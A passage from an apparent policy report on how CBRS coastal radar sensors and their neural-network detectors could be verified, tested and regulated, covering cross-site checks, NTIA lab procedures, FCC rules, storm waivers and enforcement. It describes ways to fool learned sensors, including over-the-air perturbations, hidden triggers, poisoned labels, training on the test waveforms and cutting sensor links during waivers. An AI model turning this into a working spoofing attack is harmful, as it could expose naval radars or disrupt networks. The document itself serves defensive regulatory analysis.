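A regulator who is allowed to see both the model and the recordings can simply run the model again, which takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. At the 113 milliseconds per decision that Khan and colleagues measured for their spectrogram network, 299 recordings would take about 34 seconds. The proof is worth the extra computation only for someone without that access, such as a licensee who suspects it is losing its channel to false alarms.

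### What a valid proof still accepts

None of these methods detects a perturbation sent over the air. Suppose a boat adds a signal a to the radar signal y, and the sensor's network classifies the sum as an empty channel. The signature, the attestation and the proof are all valid, because the device sent the report and the approved network computed f(y + a) from what the antenna received, but the output is wrong because the radar is using the channel. The methods also fail to detect jamming, an imitated radar, or a hidden trigger that was already in the model when the regulator approved it.

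Cryptography also only partly supports the third claim, because the wave that reaches the antenna carries no signature. A manufacturer can seal the amplifier and digitiser in one unit that signs the samples as it produces them. That protects everything after the digitiser, but someone could still disconnect the antenna and plug in a signal generator.

A sensor's self-calibration can miss problems with its antenna. *NASCTN CBRS SEA High-Fidelity Data Products for ML-Based Signal Classification* (Sanders and Schumann, 2026) describes government sensors near the coast that calibrate themselves every hour using a built-in noise source of known strength. This tests the receiver but not the antenna. Testing the whole path, including the antenna, requires a signal that arrives through the air.

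### Comparing what several sites receive

An outsider can check the fourth claim by testing whether the recordings from several places fit a single transmitter in a plausible position. Suppose sensor A is on the shore, sensor B is 30 km along the coast, and a ship is 40 km straight out to sea from A. The ship is then 50 km from B, and in free space its signal is only about 2 dB weaker there than at A. A boat imitating the ship's radar from 1 km off A is 30 km from B, so its signal is about 29.5 dB weaker at B than at A. The boat can therefore match the ship's signal strength at one sensor but not at both.

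Arrival times differ too. The ship's pulses reach A 33 microseconds before B, while the boat's pulses reach A 97 microseconds before B. Sensors with satellite-synchronised clocks can easily measure such differences. If the radar has a rotating antenna, its beam also sweeps across the two sensors in turn. They are 37 degrees apart as seen from the ship, so with one rotation every 4 seconds, the signal peaks at the two sensors about 0.4 seconds apart. The signal from a boat with a simple antenna reaches both almost at once.

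A sensor with several antennas can also measure direction. If two antennas are half a wavelength apart, a wave from straight ahead reaches both at the same time, and a wave from 30 degrees to one side reaches one a quarter of a cycle after the other. The direction may be enough to tell a transmitter on land from one at sea, and bearings taken from two sites cross at the source.

Real signal paths are less regular than this example. Hills block signals, and layers of air over the sea can carry them far beyond the horizon. A check on signal strength therefore needs a wide tolerance, which makes it easier for an imitator to pass. Timing and direction are harder to fake, but checking them requires raw samples or several antennas at each site.

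A different kind of detector can test the same recording. Sanders and Schumann use a simple one that compares each channel's peak and average power with its median. Radar pulses are so short that they raise the peak but barely change the median. The researchers measured noise and ordinary base station signals in Boulder, Colorado, far from any ship, and treat anything that fits neither pattern as a possible incumbent. An attacker can't remove the peak by adding power, but it can raise the median. Lowering the peak-to-median ratio by 10 dB this way requires a background ten times as strong, which an operator could notice.

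### When one perturbation fools several sites

Comparing sites works best against a perturbation tuned to one of them. At another site, the perturbation arrives with a different phase and timing and mixes with different background signals, so it may have little effect, as happened at the second receiver in the simulation by Kim and colleagues. In the example, the boat's signal is also about 900 times weaker at B than at A.

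These differences matter much less in several situations:

- The sensors use spectrograms, which makes phase less important, and the attacker sends a universal perturbation.
- The attacker places a separate transmitter near each site.
- All sites run the same model and it contains a hidden trigger.
- Only one sensor can receive the radar, so there is nothing to compare it with.

Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of extra sites. If an attack fools each of three sensors 10% of the time, independently, it fools all three once in a thousand attempts. But if half of those failures come from a shared weakness, it fools all three about 5% of the time, or fifty times as often. The number of sensors is therefore a poor measure of how good a cross-check is. Sites with different models, trained on different recordings, would be worth more than a larger number of identical ones.

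### Surprise test transmissions

An outsider can also create a case where it knows the right answer. A regulator could transmit radar-like pulses from a boat at times unknown to the sensor operator, then compare the sensor's reports with the boat's log. Publishing a hash of the schedule beforehand would show that the regulator did not choose the times afterwards.

By the same calculation as for the audit, 299 tests without a miss show with 95% confidence that the sensor detects at least 99% of such signals. At two tests a week, that would take almost three years, and the result would apply only to the waveforms, distances and weather tested. A dishonest operator could program its sensors to recognise test pulses, so the regulator would have to vary the pulses as much as real radar pulses vary.

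Random tests are good at finding a sensor that is broken or switched off, but poor at finding an attacker who is rarely active. If an attack is under way 1% of the time, it takes 299 tests to have a 95% chance that at least one coincides with it. Random tests would almost certainly miss an attack timed to the passage of a single ship.

Each successful test also clears a channel unnecessarily. The regulator could tell the SAS to disregard the detection once the sensor has reported it, but an attacker who forged that message could hide a real ship.

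### An independent look at CBRS

The most substantial outside check on CBRS comes from the National Advanced Spectrum and Communications Test Network (NASCTN), a group of US agencies hosted by NIST. The military's communications agency asked NASCTN to assess how well commercial users and military radars share spectrum. NIST's *CBRS Sharing Ecosystem Assessment* (2021) describes the five-year project.

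The original plan, NASCTN's *CBRS Sharing Ecosystem Assessment* (2022), proposed a direct test of ESC sensors in which a navy ship would switch its radar on and off at agreed times while engineers independently measured the signal at the ESC sites. The test would have measured the sensors' rates of correct and false detection against a known signal. The plan also listed the test's drawbacks, which were close coordination with the navy, possible disruption for CBRS users, and a campaign too short to cover a representative range of weather. NASCTN did not intend to determine who was responsible for any error.

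*DRAFT CBRS Ecosystem Sharing Assessment (SEA) Test and Metrology Test Plan* (McGillivray, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) still included the test in November 2023. By September 2024, *NASCTN CBRS Sharing Ecosystem Assessment* (McGillivray, Nguyen and Schumann, 2024) no longer included it and listed only passive observation and long-term analysis.

NASCTN built its own sensors for the passive part, and MITRE (2026) documents their design. Eight sites are in Virginia and southern California, and a ninth in Boulder serves as a control. Each sensor steps through 18 channels from 3530 to 3710 MHz, measures each for 4 seconds and returns to it after about 90 seconds. It therefore observes any one channel less than 5% of the time. It computes summaries of the signal's power and discards the raw samples. This reduces the data more than 10,000-fold, but nobody can later run a radar detector on the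 raw samples.

Anyone can download more than 20 sensor-years of measurements, taken from summer 2024 to summer 2026, from NASCTN's *SEA Data*. *Citizen's Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) Sharing Ecosystem Assessment (SEA) Sensor Data Manual* (Sanders, Romaniello and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the sensor at Hampton University in Virginia. At 12:00 UTC on March 30, 2025, the sensor recorded normal base-station signals between 3640 and 3650 MHz. At 13:00 it recorded strong, narrow pulses every millisecond and no base-station activity. Sanders and colleagues think the pulses probably came from an incumbent. They also show strong signals that appeared at three sites on the east coast, and point out that several sensors can corroborate an event that affects all nearby base stations.

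The Hampton recording is what one would expect if the ESC had detected a radar and the SAS had cleared the channel, but NASCTN had no ESC record to confirm that this happened. NASCTN had hoped to check compliance with the FCC's rules directly, which would have required such records. *DRAFT CBRS Ecosystem Sharing Assessment (SEA) Test and Metrology Test Plan* (Schumann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team could not obtain them. NASCTN's replies to comments on the plan, published as *Task 1 Test Plan Consolidated Adjudicated Comment Matrix* (2024), state that the extra data "did not come to fruition".

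Sanders and Schumann report that active tests eventually took place in the harbour zones of Norfolk and San Diego. Federal incumbents took part in these coordinated campaigns, and the team measured how CBRS responded from end to end. This is the best kind of evidence so far, because somebody knew when the incumbent was transmitting. But Sanders and Schumann's August 2026 presentation gives neither the response times nor a detection rate. An end-to-end test also can't distinguish a slow sensor from a slow SAS without records from both.

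### Why the assessment cannot settle one decision

Suppose a licensee wants to know whether the ESC's report of a shipborne radar last Tuesday was true. If the NASCTN sensor recorded no pulses, the report may have been false. But the radar may also have been out of that sensor's range, or it may have transmitted while the sensor was tuned to another channel.

A missed detection is equally hard to establish. Base station signals may appear alongside radar pulses even if everything worked, because an active zone does not stop every station from transmitting. In NASCTN's 2022 simulation of the zone off San Diego, 10,529 of 19,501 stations could keep transmitting. McGillivray and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that NASCTN's sensors can't tell which stations a signal comes from.

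The sensors also cannot measure whether the ship's radar was adequately protected. According to Schumann and colleagues, that would require receivers at several points at sea inside the zone, able to measure signals as weak as −144 dBm in a 10 MHz channel. NASCTN's sensors are outside the zone and can measure only down to about −100 dBm, a power level 25,000 times higher.

NCTA (2023), the cable industry's trade association, told the NTIA that there had been no reports of harmful interference to protected incumbents. NCTA has an interest in the band's success, and wide safety margins could produce the same result even with imperfect sensors. McGillivray and colleagues modelled the original rules for the zone off Norfolk with a 368 km neighbourhood for the stronger class of base station. A later revision, CBRS 2.0, reduces this to 80 km for those stations with antennas more than 6 metres up.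 With smaller margins, a missed detection may have more noticeable effects.

### Letting the incumbent give notice

An incumbent could also tell the SAS when it needs the band, which is how CBRS already works in some places. McGillivray and colleagues distinguish zones that an ESC serves, zones that an incumbent activates through an online portal, and zones that are always active. Near Norfolk, the portal zones include Newport News, Dahlgren, Wallops Island and Patuxent River.

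In 2021 the NTIA proposed a broader system called the Incumbent Informing Capability. Federal users would enter the frequencies, places and times they need, and the system would pass the restrictions to the SAS. No sensor would have to recognise a radar, so perturbations and imitated pulses would not affect the decision. The system could also eliminate the whisper zones around coastal sensors.

Attackers would then target the messages. A forged notice could force users out of a whole zone, and a forged cancellation could expose a ship to interference. Signatures help, but they do not stop someone with a stolen login or catch a wrong date entered by a clerk. If a missing message means that the band is free, an attacker can also cause a missed detection by cutting the connection. A safer design would require a signed "all clear" that expires after a few minutes, so that users must leave the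 band if the connection is cut. Attackers could still cause false alarms, but they could no longer hide a radar just by blocking messages.

Secrecy is the harder problem, because a schedule reveals a ship's plans in advance to everyone who can read it or break into it. A sensor reveals the ship only after its radar is on, when anyone in range with a receiver could detect it anyway. A ship that changes course may also have to send a schedule update just when it wants to stay silent.

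Outsiders can already watch base stations leave a channel, and NASCTN's public data contain such events, so the difference is smaller than it looks. The navy could add decoys by activating a zone when no ship is there. If ships need a zone one day in ten and the navy adds decoys on another day in ten, an observer who infers a ship from an active zone is right only half the time, but commercial users lose twice as many days.

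Sharing on the coast still relies on sensing. The Incumbent Informing Capability, through which incumbents would give notice of their spectrum use, is still a proposal. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of federal incumbent users*, in the text as revised in January 2026, requires a SAS to follow information from an approved ESC for 3550 to 3650 MHz, with some exceptions. NCTA summarises an advisory report that recommended exploring alternatives to the ESC. A report on faster sharing by WInnForum (2025), the industry group that develops CBRS standards, covers more robust ways to detect incumbents or be informed by them.

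The two methods could also be checked against each other. The navy could privately compare its own radar logs with the ESC's reports and publish only the error rates. This would provide the ground truth that NASCTN's passive measurements lack without revealing where any ship had been, but the public would still have to trust the navy's figures.

### How many independent sensor networks are left?

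One company's sensors can check another's only if the two companies don't share them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Spectrum Sharing Schemes* (2022) counts three approved ESC registrations, matching the FCC's 2024 list of three operators: CommScope, Federated Wireless and Google. But CommScope and Google announced in 2018 that they would build their network together. If they still share it, the three operators have only two physical sensor networks.

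*Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Google stopped accepting new SAS customers on June 10, 2026, and will close the service a year later. The company's statement covers only the SAS, so the future of its share of the coastal sensors is unclear, and all three ESC operators remain on the FCC's list. But Google will have less reason to pay for the sensors once it has no SAS customers who need them to operate near the coast.

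Other SAS operators, including Nokia, Sony and Red Technologies, can take over Google's customers. None of these three is on the FCC's list of ESC operators, so they would have to get radar reports from someone else's network. Competition between SAS companies therefore doesn't provide independent observations of the radar.

According to Neenan, Federated Wireless reported handling 75% of all CBRS base stations in September 2025, and Fierce Network put the figure at 83% in June 2026. Neenan later gave about 85% of "the market" for June, without saying how he measured it. The difference between 83% and 85% may only be rounding. On either figure, Federated coordinated roughly five of every six base stations before Google's closure, and it probably stands to gain more.

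Those shares show how much depends on one company that runs both a SAS and an ESC, although they do not measure the sensor networks. If its sensors miss a radar, another company's sensors help only if they cover the same water and their reports reach the SAS that controls the base stations.

Sun's *From Sensing to Sharing*, a presentation from the cable industry's research laboratory CableLabs, proposes a sensing network that includes sensors in mobile-network equipment. Such sensors could be numerous, but nearby base stations might drown out a faint radar. The sensors' owners would gain airtime by reporting a channel "idle" and lose the use of it by reporting a radar, so their radar reports would be more credible than their idle reports.

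For now, the most practical cross-check may be to compare the existing ESC networks where their coverage overlaps. A regulator could count how often one network reports a radar and the other does not, without publishing the times or places. If disagreements rose suddenly in one area, the regulator could send a test boat there to help determine which network was wrong.

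## What do licensing rules test, and what would they have to add?

The FCC must approve an ESC before it may supply radar reports to a SAS. Section 96.67 of the FCC's rules sets the conditions for approval, and the NTIA published the laboratory test in 2017. Both guard against sensors that work badly, but neither requires testing them against deliberate deception.

### The conditions for approval

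Under section 96.67, as published by eCFR, a private company must run the ESC and generally may not rely on the government to tell it when radars are operating. The other main conditions are:

- Approval: the FCC must approve the ESC before it operates, and may later revoke or change the approval or attach conditions to it.
- Accurate detection: the ESC must accurately detect federal signals with approved methods that "ensure" that base stations relying on it cause no harmful interference.
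- Security: the operator must protect the signal information that the ESC detects and passes on.
- Answers on request: the ESC must always be ready to give FCC staff any information it has collected or communicated.
- Limited retention: the ESC may not store, retain, transmit or disclose information about the movement, position or other operations of federal systems, beyond what the rules require for it to work.

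The security condition covers information the ESC has already detected, so it gives little protection against a perturbation, which acts on the signal at the antenna before detection.

### Investigating without records

FCC staff may ask for anything the ESC has collected, but the operator may already have had to delete it. If a ship's crew reported interference days after it happened, an investigator would want the sensor's raw samples, the network's score, the threshold and the software version. The investigator could then rerun the network, try a matched filter on the same recording and look for an added signal.

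Raw samples of a radar also reveal its waveform, and a series of detection times from neighbouring sensors reveals a ship's course. The ban on retention therefore covers much of the most useful evidence. It probably covers recordings of fake radar signals too, because an operator who can't tell a good imitation from a real radar has to treat both as sensitive. After a missed detection, the operator has no reason to save the recording, since the sensor found nothing in it.

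The SAS must keep most of its own records for at least 60 months, but records about federal transmissions follow retention policies that the FCC sets when it approves an ESC. The FCC can also ask the SAS to confirm that base stations in an area shut down or changed frequency after an ESC report. That would show whether the SAS acted on the report, but not whether the report was correct.

### The laboratory procedure

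*Procedures for Laboratory Testing of Environmental Sensing Capability Sensor Devices* (Sanders, Carroll and colleagues, 2017) describes the NTIA's test. Engineers in Boulder, Colorado, usually feed artificial radar pulses into the sensor through a cable. Each trial is one burst of pulses, like the group a sensor receives as a radar's beam sweeps past, and the sensor has five seconds to report the burst.

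The pulses come from five families, called waveform bins. For each trial, a program picks random values within these ranges:

| Bin | Pulse length (microseconds) | Frequency sweep within a pulse (MHz) | Pulses per second | Pulses per burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5–2.5 | None | 900–1,100 | 15–40 |
| 2 | 13–52 | None | 300–3,000 | 5–20 |
| 3 | 3–5 | 50–100 | 300–3,000 | 8–24 |
| 4 | 10–30 | 1–10 | 300–3,000 | 2–8 |
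| 5 | 50–100 | 50–100 | 300–3,000 | 8–24 |

Bin 1 resembles the main naval radar using the band in 2017. The other four simulate designs the military might use later.

The engineers run nominally at least 100 trials per bin, with the pulses at a peak power of −89 dBm/MHz. If the sensor passes, they repeat the trials with Gaussian noise at an average of −109 dBm/MHz, the highest background that a SAS should allow around a coastal sensor. The sensor must declare a radar with 99% probability within 60 seconds, and the standard error of that figure may not exceed 1%. The NTIA sends the results to the FCC, which decides whether to approve the ESC.

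Seven months later, Sanders, Sole and colleagues (2018) changed 10% of the waveforms in bins 3 to 5 in *Further Procedures for Laboratory Testing of Environmental Sensing Capability Sensor Devices*. The frequency of the changed waveforms follows a curve instead of rising or falling at a constant rate, as they expected it would in some future radars. The NTIA began testing the sensors from CommScope, Federated Wireless and Google in October 2018, and the FCC approved all three ESCs in April 2019.

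### What a hundred trials can show

The number of trials comes from the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the detection rate and n is the number of trials. A standard error of one percentage point requires 99 trials at a detection rate of 99% and 900 trials at a rate of 90%.

This formula is misleading when a sensor makes no errors in a test, because 100 detections in 100 trials give a standard error of zero. A sensor that detects only 97% of bursts would still have a 4.8% chance of a perfect run (0.97¹⁰⁰), so a perfect run shows with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is at least about 97%. Showing a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would take 299 detections in a row, the same number as in the surprise test transmissions described earlier.

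That shortfall matters less than it seems, because the 99% requirement applies to declaring a radar within a minute, and a minute usually contains several bursts. Sanders (2017), in *Distinction Between Radar Declaration and Pulse Burst Detection*, gives the relationship for a sensor that needs to detect only one of N bursts:

P(declaration) = 1 − (1 − P(burst detection))ᴺ

In Sanders's example, the sensor receives five bursts and detects each with a probability of 60%, which gives it a 98.98% chance of declaring the radar. A sensor that detects 97% of bursts would need only two to reach 99.9%. Testing single bursts also saves time. If the sensor declared radars 90% of the time, measuring that rate directly would take 900 one-minute trials, or about two working days for a single waveform.

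The calculation assumes that detecting one burst is independent of detecting the next. Sanders considers this reasonable because the bursts and the path between radar and sensor keep changing. An attacker who exploits the same weakness in the model for the whole minute can break the assumption. In the worst case, the sensor detects either all five bursts or none, and the chance of declaring the radar present in Sanders's example falls from 99% to 60%.

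Some radars leave little margin for error even without an attack. Sanders points out that a frequency-hopping radar may give a sensor only one detection per channel in a minute. The declaration then depends on a single burst, unless the ESC combines detections from several channels or sensors.

### Noise is not the worst case

Sanders and colleagues chose Gaussian noise because every laboratory can reproduce it, whereas the power of an LTE phone signal changes with traffic and has no fixed average. They also regard Gaussian noise as the worst case for interference tests because it is uncorrelated with the structure of any signal.

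That is a reasonable approximation for interference unrelated to the detector's design, but it is wrong for an attacker who shapes a signal to fit a particular model. In the linear model described earlier, such a signal has the same effect as noise 27 dB stronger. At −109 dBm/MHz, it could therefore move the score as far as noise at −82 dBm/MHz, which is stronger than the test radar's peak. An outside attacker would rarely get the full advantage, but a test with random noise can't show how much of it they could get.

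Noise may also be a poor substitute for ordinary phone traffic. Sanders and colleagues argue that LTE base station signals have the same statistics as Gaussian noise. The match may be close enough for a detector that measures power, but phone signals appear as blocks on a spectrogram, and a neural network can respond to their shape. A learned sensor could pass the test in smooth noise and do worse near a busy phone network.

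### What else the procedure leaves untested

Companies applying for approval can get the program that generates the test waveforms. This helps engineers find faults before the official test, but it also lets them train a neural network on as many of the program's pulses as they like. At the smallest step sizes the procedure allows, bin 1 has only 2,646 combinations of pulse length, pulse rate and burst size, so a training set could include them all. The test would then measure how well the network recognises the program's pulses, which is weaker evidence of how well it detects real radars.

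The procedure also has gaps that matter for any kind of sensor:

- False alarms have no pass mark. The example table of results has columns for burst detection and radar declaration, but none for false alarms.
- Testers do not certify the antenna, because they set the radar's power at the receiver's input. The results don't show how well the antenna rejects signals from inland.
- The tested unit needs an output that shows every detection and a quick reset. The reset may be absent from sensors in the field, so the two versions can run different software.
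- A radar in the neighbouring band may send stray pulses at the same time as the radar the sensor has to find. Sanders and colleagues call this problem "unbounded" and say that only a test with two ships and a coastal sensor could fully reproduce it. The laboratory makes 25 observations instead.

In the part of the procedure closest to an attack, the engineers observe how the sensor behaves in excessive noise. They raise the noise to −89 dBm/MHz, a hundred times the normal limit, for 15 minutes and record whether the sensor reports a problem, but they do not grade the result as a pass or fail. The applicants had already said they could not guarantee detection above the limit.

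The NTIA could fairly reply that it wrote the procedure to measure reliability. Weather, ships and base stations do not create conditions designed to exploit a sensor's weaknesses, so random trials are a sensible way to estimate how often it will fail in ordinary use. Sanders and colleagues also say the procedure may not be comprehensive and may change with experience. FCC approval is therefore not evidence that a learned sensor can resist deliberate deception.

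### When a sensor cannot judge

An ESC that can't accurately determine whether a federal user is active must activate the DPA. The FCC attributes this rule to a 2018 order, *Promoting Investment in the 3550-3700 MHz Band*. The rule protects the navy when a sensor fails, because a power cut at the sensor clears the channels just as detecting a radar would.

Under the same rule, a saboteur can shut down commercial networks by blinding the sensor or cutting its power or data connection, which is easier than imitating a radar. Ordinary base stations nearby can already produce too much noise, so a jammer would not need unusual equipment. The rule would probably also apply when a sensor with randomised smoothing returns no result after a close vote, in which case an attacker could clear the channel by making the vote close.

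The rule protects the radar only if the sensor can recognize when background noise is too strong for it to determine whether the radar is present. A sensor that classifies strong noise as an empty channel would leave the base stations on, and the laboratory only records how the sensor responds to such noise. A simple improvement would be to make this a pass-or-fail test that requires the sensor to report the problem within 60 seconds.

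### How the FCC relaxes the rule in storms

A storm can cut the power or data connections of coastal sensors, and this rule would then force base stations off the air just when people need them. The FCC therefore grants temporary waivers. Its *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2026), the September order for Hurricane Lowell in Hawaii, lists 18 earlier waivers since September 2022.

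Federated Wireless estimated how many base stations each storm could affect, starting with about 500 for Hurricane Lowell. The FCC reports about 2,000 in Guam for Typhoon Sinlaku in April 2026 and, in its January order, about 25,000 for Winter Storm Fern. The largest estimate is about 60,000, for Tropical Storm Bertha in July. The FCC's order for Bertha lists seven DPAs, so an attacker who disabled the sensors for a few DPAs could stop a very large number of stations from transmitting.

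Under a waiver, Federated Wireless may treat the affected zones as inactive even though it has no information from their sensors. The September order sets five conditions:

1. The waiver applies only while the sensors can't reach the company's SAS because of a power or data connection failure.
2. It ends on September 18, 2026, or earlier if power and connections return.
3. The company must confirm the return of power and connections to the FCC, the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) and the navy within three business days.
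4. To get an extension, the company must explain what it has done to restore the sensors and what remains to be done. It must apply at least three business days before the waiver ends.
5. The company must activate a zone immediately if the FCC, the NTIA or the Department of War tells it to.

The first condition keeps the fail-safe rule in force against jamming, because a jammed sensor can still reach the SAS. But the condition doesn't require the storm to have caused the failure, so someone who cut a sensor's data cable during the waiver could cause a missed detection instead of a false alarm. The fifth condition limits this risk, because the government can report a radar that the sensors can't. Wherever the sensors are disconnected, the navy's protection depends on these government reports for up to two weeks.

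### Software that changes after approval

The FCC also regulates changes to an ESC after approval. Under the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology Announce the Approval* (2019), operators must report "substantive changes", such as a new type of sensor, a different sensor configuration or a modification to cover another DPA. If the FCC decides that a change needs more testing, the operator must complete the tests before putting the change into use. The FCC can suspend or revoke the approval of an operator that breaks these rules.

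In July 2019, the FCC gave the sensor installations a separate approval covering their locations, configuration and coverage, and required operators to update their registrations whenever these changed. The operators asked the FCC to keep those registrations confidential, although the lists of covered zones are public.

The approval notice does not mention retrained neural networks or new detection thresholds. Either could change how the sensor responds to every signal, so the case for treating both as substantive changes is strong. But an operator could argue that the sensor and its configuration are the same as before. The FCC might not learn of the update unless the sensor used attestation to prove which model and settings it had loaded.

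A test result from before a network was retrained is weak evidence about the retrained network. Retraining may improve its average accuracy but leave it unable to recognise one kind of radar. The network may also have learned from poisoned labels or acquired a hidden trigger.

At five seconds per trial, retesting a sensor with 299 trials for each of the five bins, both with and without noise, would take just over four hours. The original procedure allows up to 80 working hours for certification. The laboratory could keep a copy of each approved sensor and test every update automatically. It could also run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine each recording for which their results differ.

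### Requirements that would close the gaps

Most of the possible requirements below are inferences from the evidence on attacks and defences. The last column shows which have a basis in an existing rule or a published design.

| Gap in the present rules | Possible requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The test includes no deliberate attack | A stated power, position and level of knowledge for the attacker | Inference; researchers already set power limits in their experiments |
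| Applicants can train on the test waveforms | Hidden tests with perturbations made for the applicant's model | Inference |
| The approval notice does not mention model updates | A retest after any change to the model or threshold | Inference from the FCC's rule on substantive changes |
| A neural network may decide alone | A classical detector as a backup | Published design by Wang and Sahay; its use as a licensing condition is an inference |
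| The operator may have to delete the evidence | Sealed logs that the operator can't read | Inference |
| Section 96.67 requires no reports of suspected attacks | Confidential incident reports | Inference; storm waivers require a different kind of report |

A requirement to resist attacks is unclear unless the regulator specifies how strong the attacker is. Suppose the attacker radiates 1 watt across 10 MHz, like the weaker class of CBRS base station, from 10 km away over open water. In free space, an antenna without gain would receive about −104 dBm/MHz, which is 5 dB above the noise in the NTIA's test. From 1 km away, the signal would be 20 dB stronger, which is 5 dB above the weakest radar that the sensor must detect.

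No sensor can resist an attack of unlimited power, so the rule would need two parts. Up to the stated limit, the sensor's output would have to be correct. Above it, the sensor would have to detect that its output was no longer reliable and then activate the DPA. The regulator should also assume that the attacker knows the model, because attacks prepared on a surrogate can work well. It would be less realistic to assume that the attacker knows the sensor's exact recording or the phase of the radio path.

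The NTIA already has much of the equipment for a hidden test. Its engineers use two signal generators to simulate two radars at once, and the second could send a perturbation instead. They would calculate the perturbation from the applicant's finished model, including any defences, and vary its phase and timing. They would also try it on empty channels to measure false alarms.

Each perturbation would have to stay on for a full minute, because the formula for independent bursts would no longer be reliable. At one minute each, 299 trials would take about five hours per bin, or 25 hours for all five bins. Testers would also need to add new attack methods as they appear.

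A classical backup would be easiest to specify for bin 1, whose pulses have no frequency sweep and a narrow range of repetition rates. The other bins would need many more templates, and each extra template adds another chance of a false alarm. The regulator would therefore have to test the two detectors together and limit their combined false alarms.

### Keeping evidence without revealing ships

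A sealed log could preserve evidence without giving the operator a history of naval movements. The sensor would encrypt each entry with a public key, and the navy would hold the matching secret key. The sensor would also send a hash of the entry to the FCC, so nobody could later change the entry unnoticed. After a complaint, the navy and the FCC would open only the entries from the relevant period, and the sensor would delete all others after a fixed time, such as 30 days.

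The log would not need every sample. At 20 million samples per second and four bytes per sample, one 20-millisecond recording per minute comes to about 2.3 gigabytes a day, compared with about 7 terabytes for continuous recording. The sensor could also log the score and software version for each decision. But if it saved extra recordings only when it detected a radar, the size of the log would reveal when ships were nearby. Entries should therefore be the same size and arrive at regular intervals.

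A sparse log could miss a brief attack, and the navy would have to hold evidence about a dispute to which it was a party. The FCC might also need to change its rules, since even an encrypted recording is stored information about a federal system. Alternatively, it could require the log for ESC operation, because section 96.67 allows an ESC to keep information that the rules require for it to operate.

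Investigators would use incident reports to decide which entries to open. The rules could require an operator to report unexplained noise above the limit, a sudden rise in radar detections at one sensor, or repeated disagreement between sensors that cover the same water. The navy could privately report interference that occurred when the ESC had found no radar. The FCC could then publish yearly totals without dates or places.

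### Lessons from other rules

The NTIA modelled its waveform bins on the rules for the 5 GHz band, where Wi-Fi routers look for radar themselves. A router must listen for a minute before using a shared channel, leave within ten seconds of detecting a radar and stay away for 30 minutes. In the tests for short-pulse radars, it must detect at least 60% of the signals in each of four types and average 80% across the types, with at least 30 trials per type. According to Keysight, which makes test equipment, testers choose the waveforms' settings at random and, for three of the types, must not repeat a waveform.

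That pass mark is much lower than the 99% for an ESC, but an error by one router affects a smaller area than an error by a coastal sensor. The 5 GHz rules also require manufacturers to stop unauthorised people from reprogramming a router beyond its certified limits. This addresses owners who disable radar avoidance, an offence for which the FCC has issued fines. Like the ESC tests, the radar tests use random waveforms and include none that an attacker has designed to fool the detector.

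The 6 GHz band avoids the problem by not relying on sensing. Its main incumbents include microwave links with fixed, licensed locations, so an automated coordinator can calculate which channels a standard-power Wi-Fi device may use. The device must check with the coordinator every day, but if it can't, it may keep operating until the end of the following day. A newer rule, in force since April 27, 2026 (CAICT, *United States*, 2026), allows some devices to use geofencing to stay out of protected areas. An attacker would have to falsify a location or a database entry instead of deceiving a radar detector. Neither approach would work for warships unless the navy disclosed where it needed protection.

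Since August 1, 2025, cybersecurity rules under the EU's Radio Equipment Directive have required internet-connected radio equipment to avoid harming networks and, depending on its function, to protect personal data and guard against fraud. The supporting standards cover access control and secure software updates, among other things. Similar rules would help keep an intruder from replacing an ESC's model or changing its threshold, but the standards include no test of whether a radio signal can fool a correctly installed neural network.

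The EU AI Act comes closest to the missing requirement. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their outputs, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Act also requires these systems to keep logs and their providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. A regulator could apply the same distinction to routine retraining of spectrum sensors.

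The Act does not govern the American coastal sensors, and even in Europe it might not cover a similar system. A sensor would count as high-risk if it were a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, or in a radio product that needs an independent assessment. A sensor that protects a radar from interference might qualify, but one that allocates commercial channels probably would not. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, although a commercial sensor that protects a navy may not be excluded. Article 15 sets no attacker power, number of trials or pass mark, so a regulator would still have to write the test.

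## How would manipulation be traced and punished?

Ex ante enforcement uses licensing tests and technical limits to try to prevent harm, while ex post enforcement finds and punishes violations after they occur. Bustamante, Das and colleagues argue in *Toward Automated Enforcement of Radio Interference* that if punishment becomes cheaper and more efficient, regulators can restrict everyone less in advance. Strict prevention can exclude users across a wide area. For example, a weather-satellite station in Maryland has an exclusion zone 126 km in radius, which keeps other users off its frequencies in Washington, Baltimore and Richmond.

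Bustamante and colleagues divide ex post enforcement into four stages: detecting the interference, gathering evidence, deciding who is liable and settling the claim. They expect automation to work best when the interference is accidental and everyone is trying to follow the rules. Rogue users, including anyone who deliberately sends perturbations, hide and adapt, so each case is different. Park (2014), in *Spectrum Security & Enforcement in Spectrum Sharing*, notes that attackers often exploit the mechanisms that make sharing possible, such as sensing and databases. An enforcement system that relies on sensor data could be attacked in the same way.

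Punishment can't replace prevention when the incumbent is a warship, because a fine paid years later doesn't help a crew whose radar failed when they needed it.

### What US law forbids

The Communications Act gives the FCC three main charges against someone who transmits. Section 301 forbids transmitting without a licence, unless the device meets the FCC's conditions for operating without one. Section 302 forbids making, selling or using equipment that doesn't comply with the FCC's rules, and the FCC applies it to jammers. Section 333 forbids wilful or malicious interference with the radio communications of a licensed or government station.

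The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2014), against the Puerto Rican internet provider CMARR, defines "wilful" broadly: an act is wilful if it is conscious and deliberate, whether or not the person meant to break the law. As evidence that the interference was wilful, the FCC cited an earlier warning from one of its agents to the company's owner.

An unlicensed device that sends perturbations is the easiest case. CBRS base stations need a certified design and permission from a SAS, so a boat that transmits in the band without them breaks section 301. The FCC would not have to prove that the signal misled a sensor, or that anyone designed it to. The transmitter may not technically be a jammer, since it need not overpower anything, but section 302 would still cover it as uncertified equipment.

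Penalties for jamming vary widely. The law firm Wilkinson Barker Knauer's *Enforcement Newsletter* (2016) reports a $34.9 million fine for a Chinese company that marketed jammers and a $48,000 fine for a Florida man who jammed mobile phone service.

### A licensed signal within its power limit

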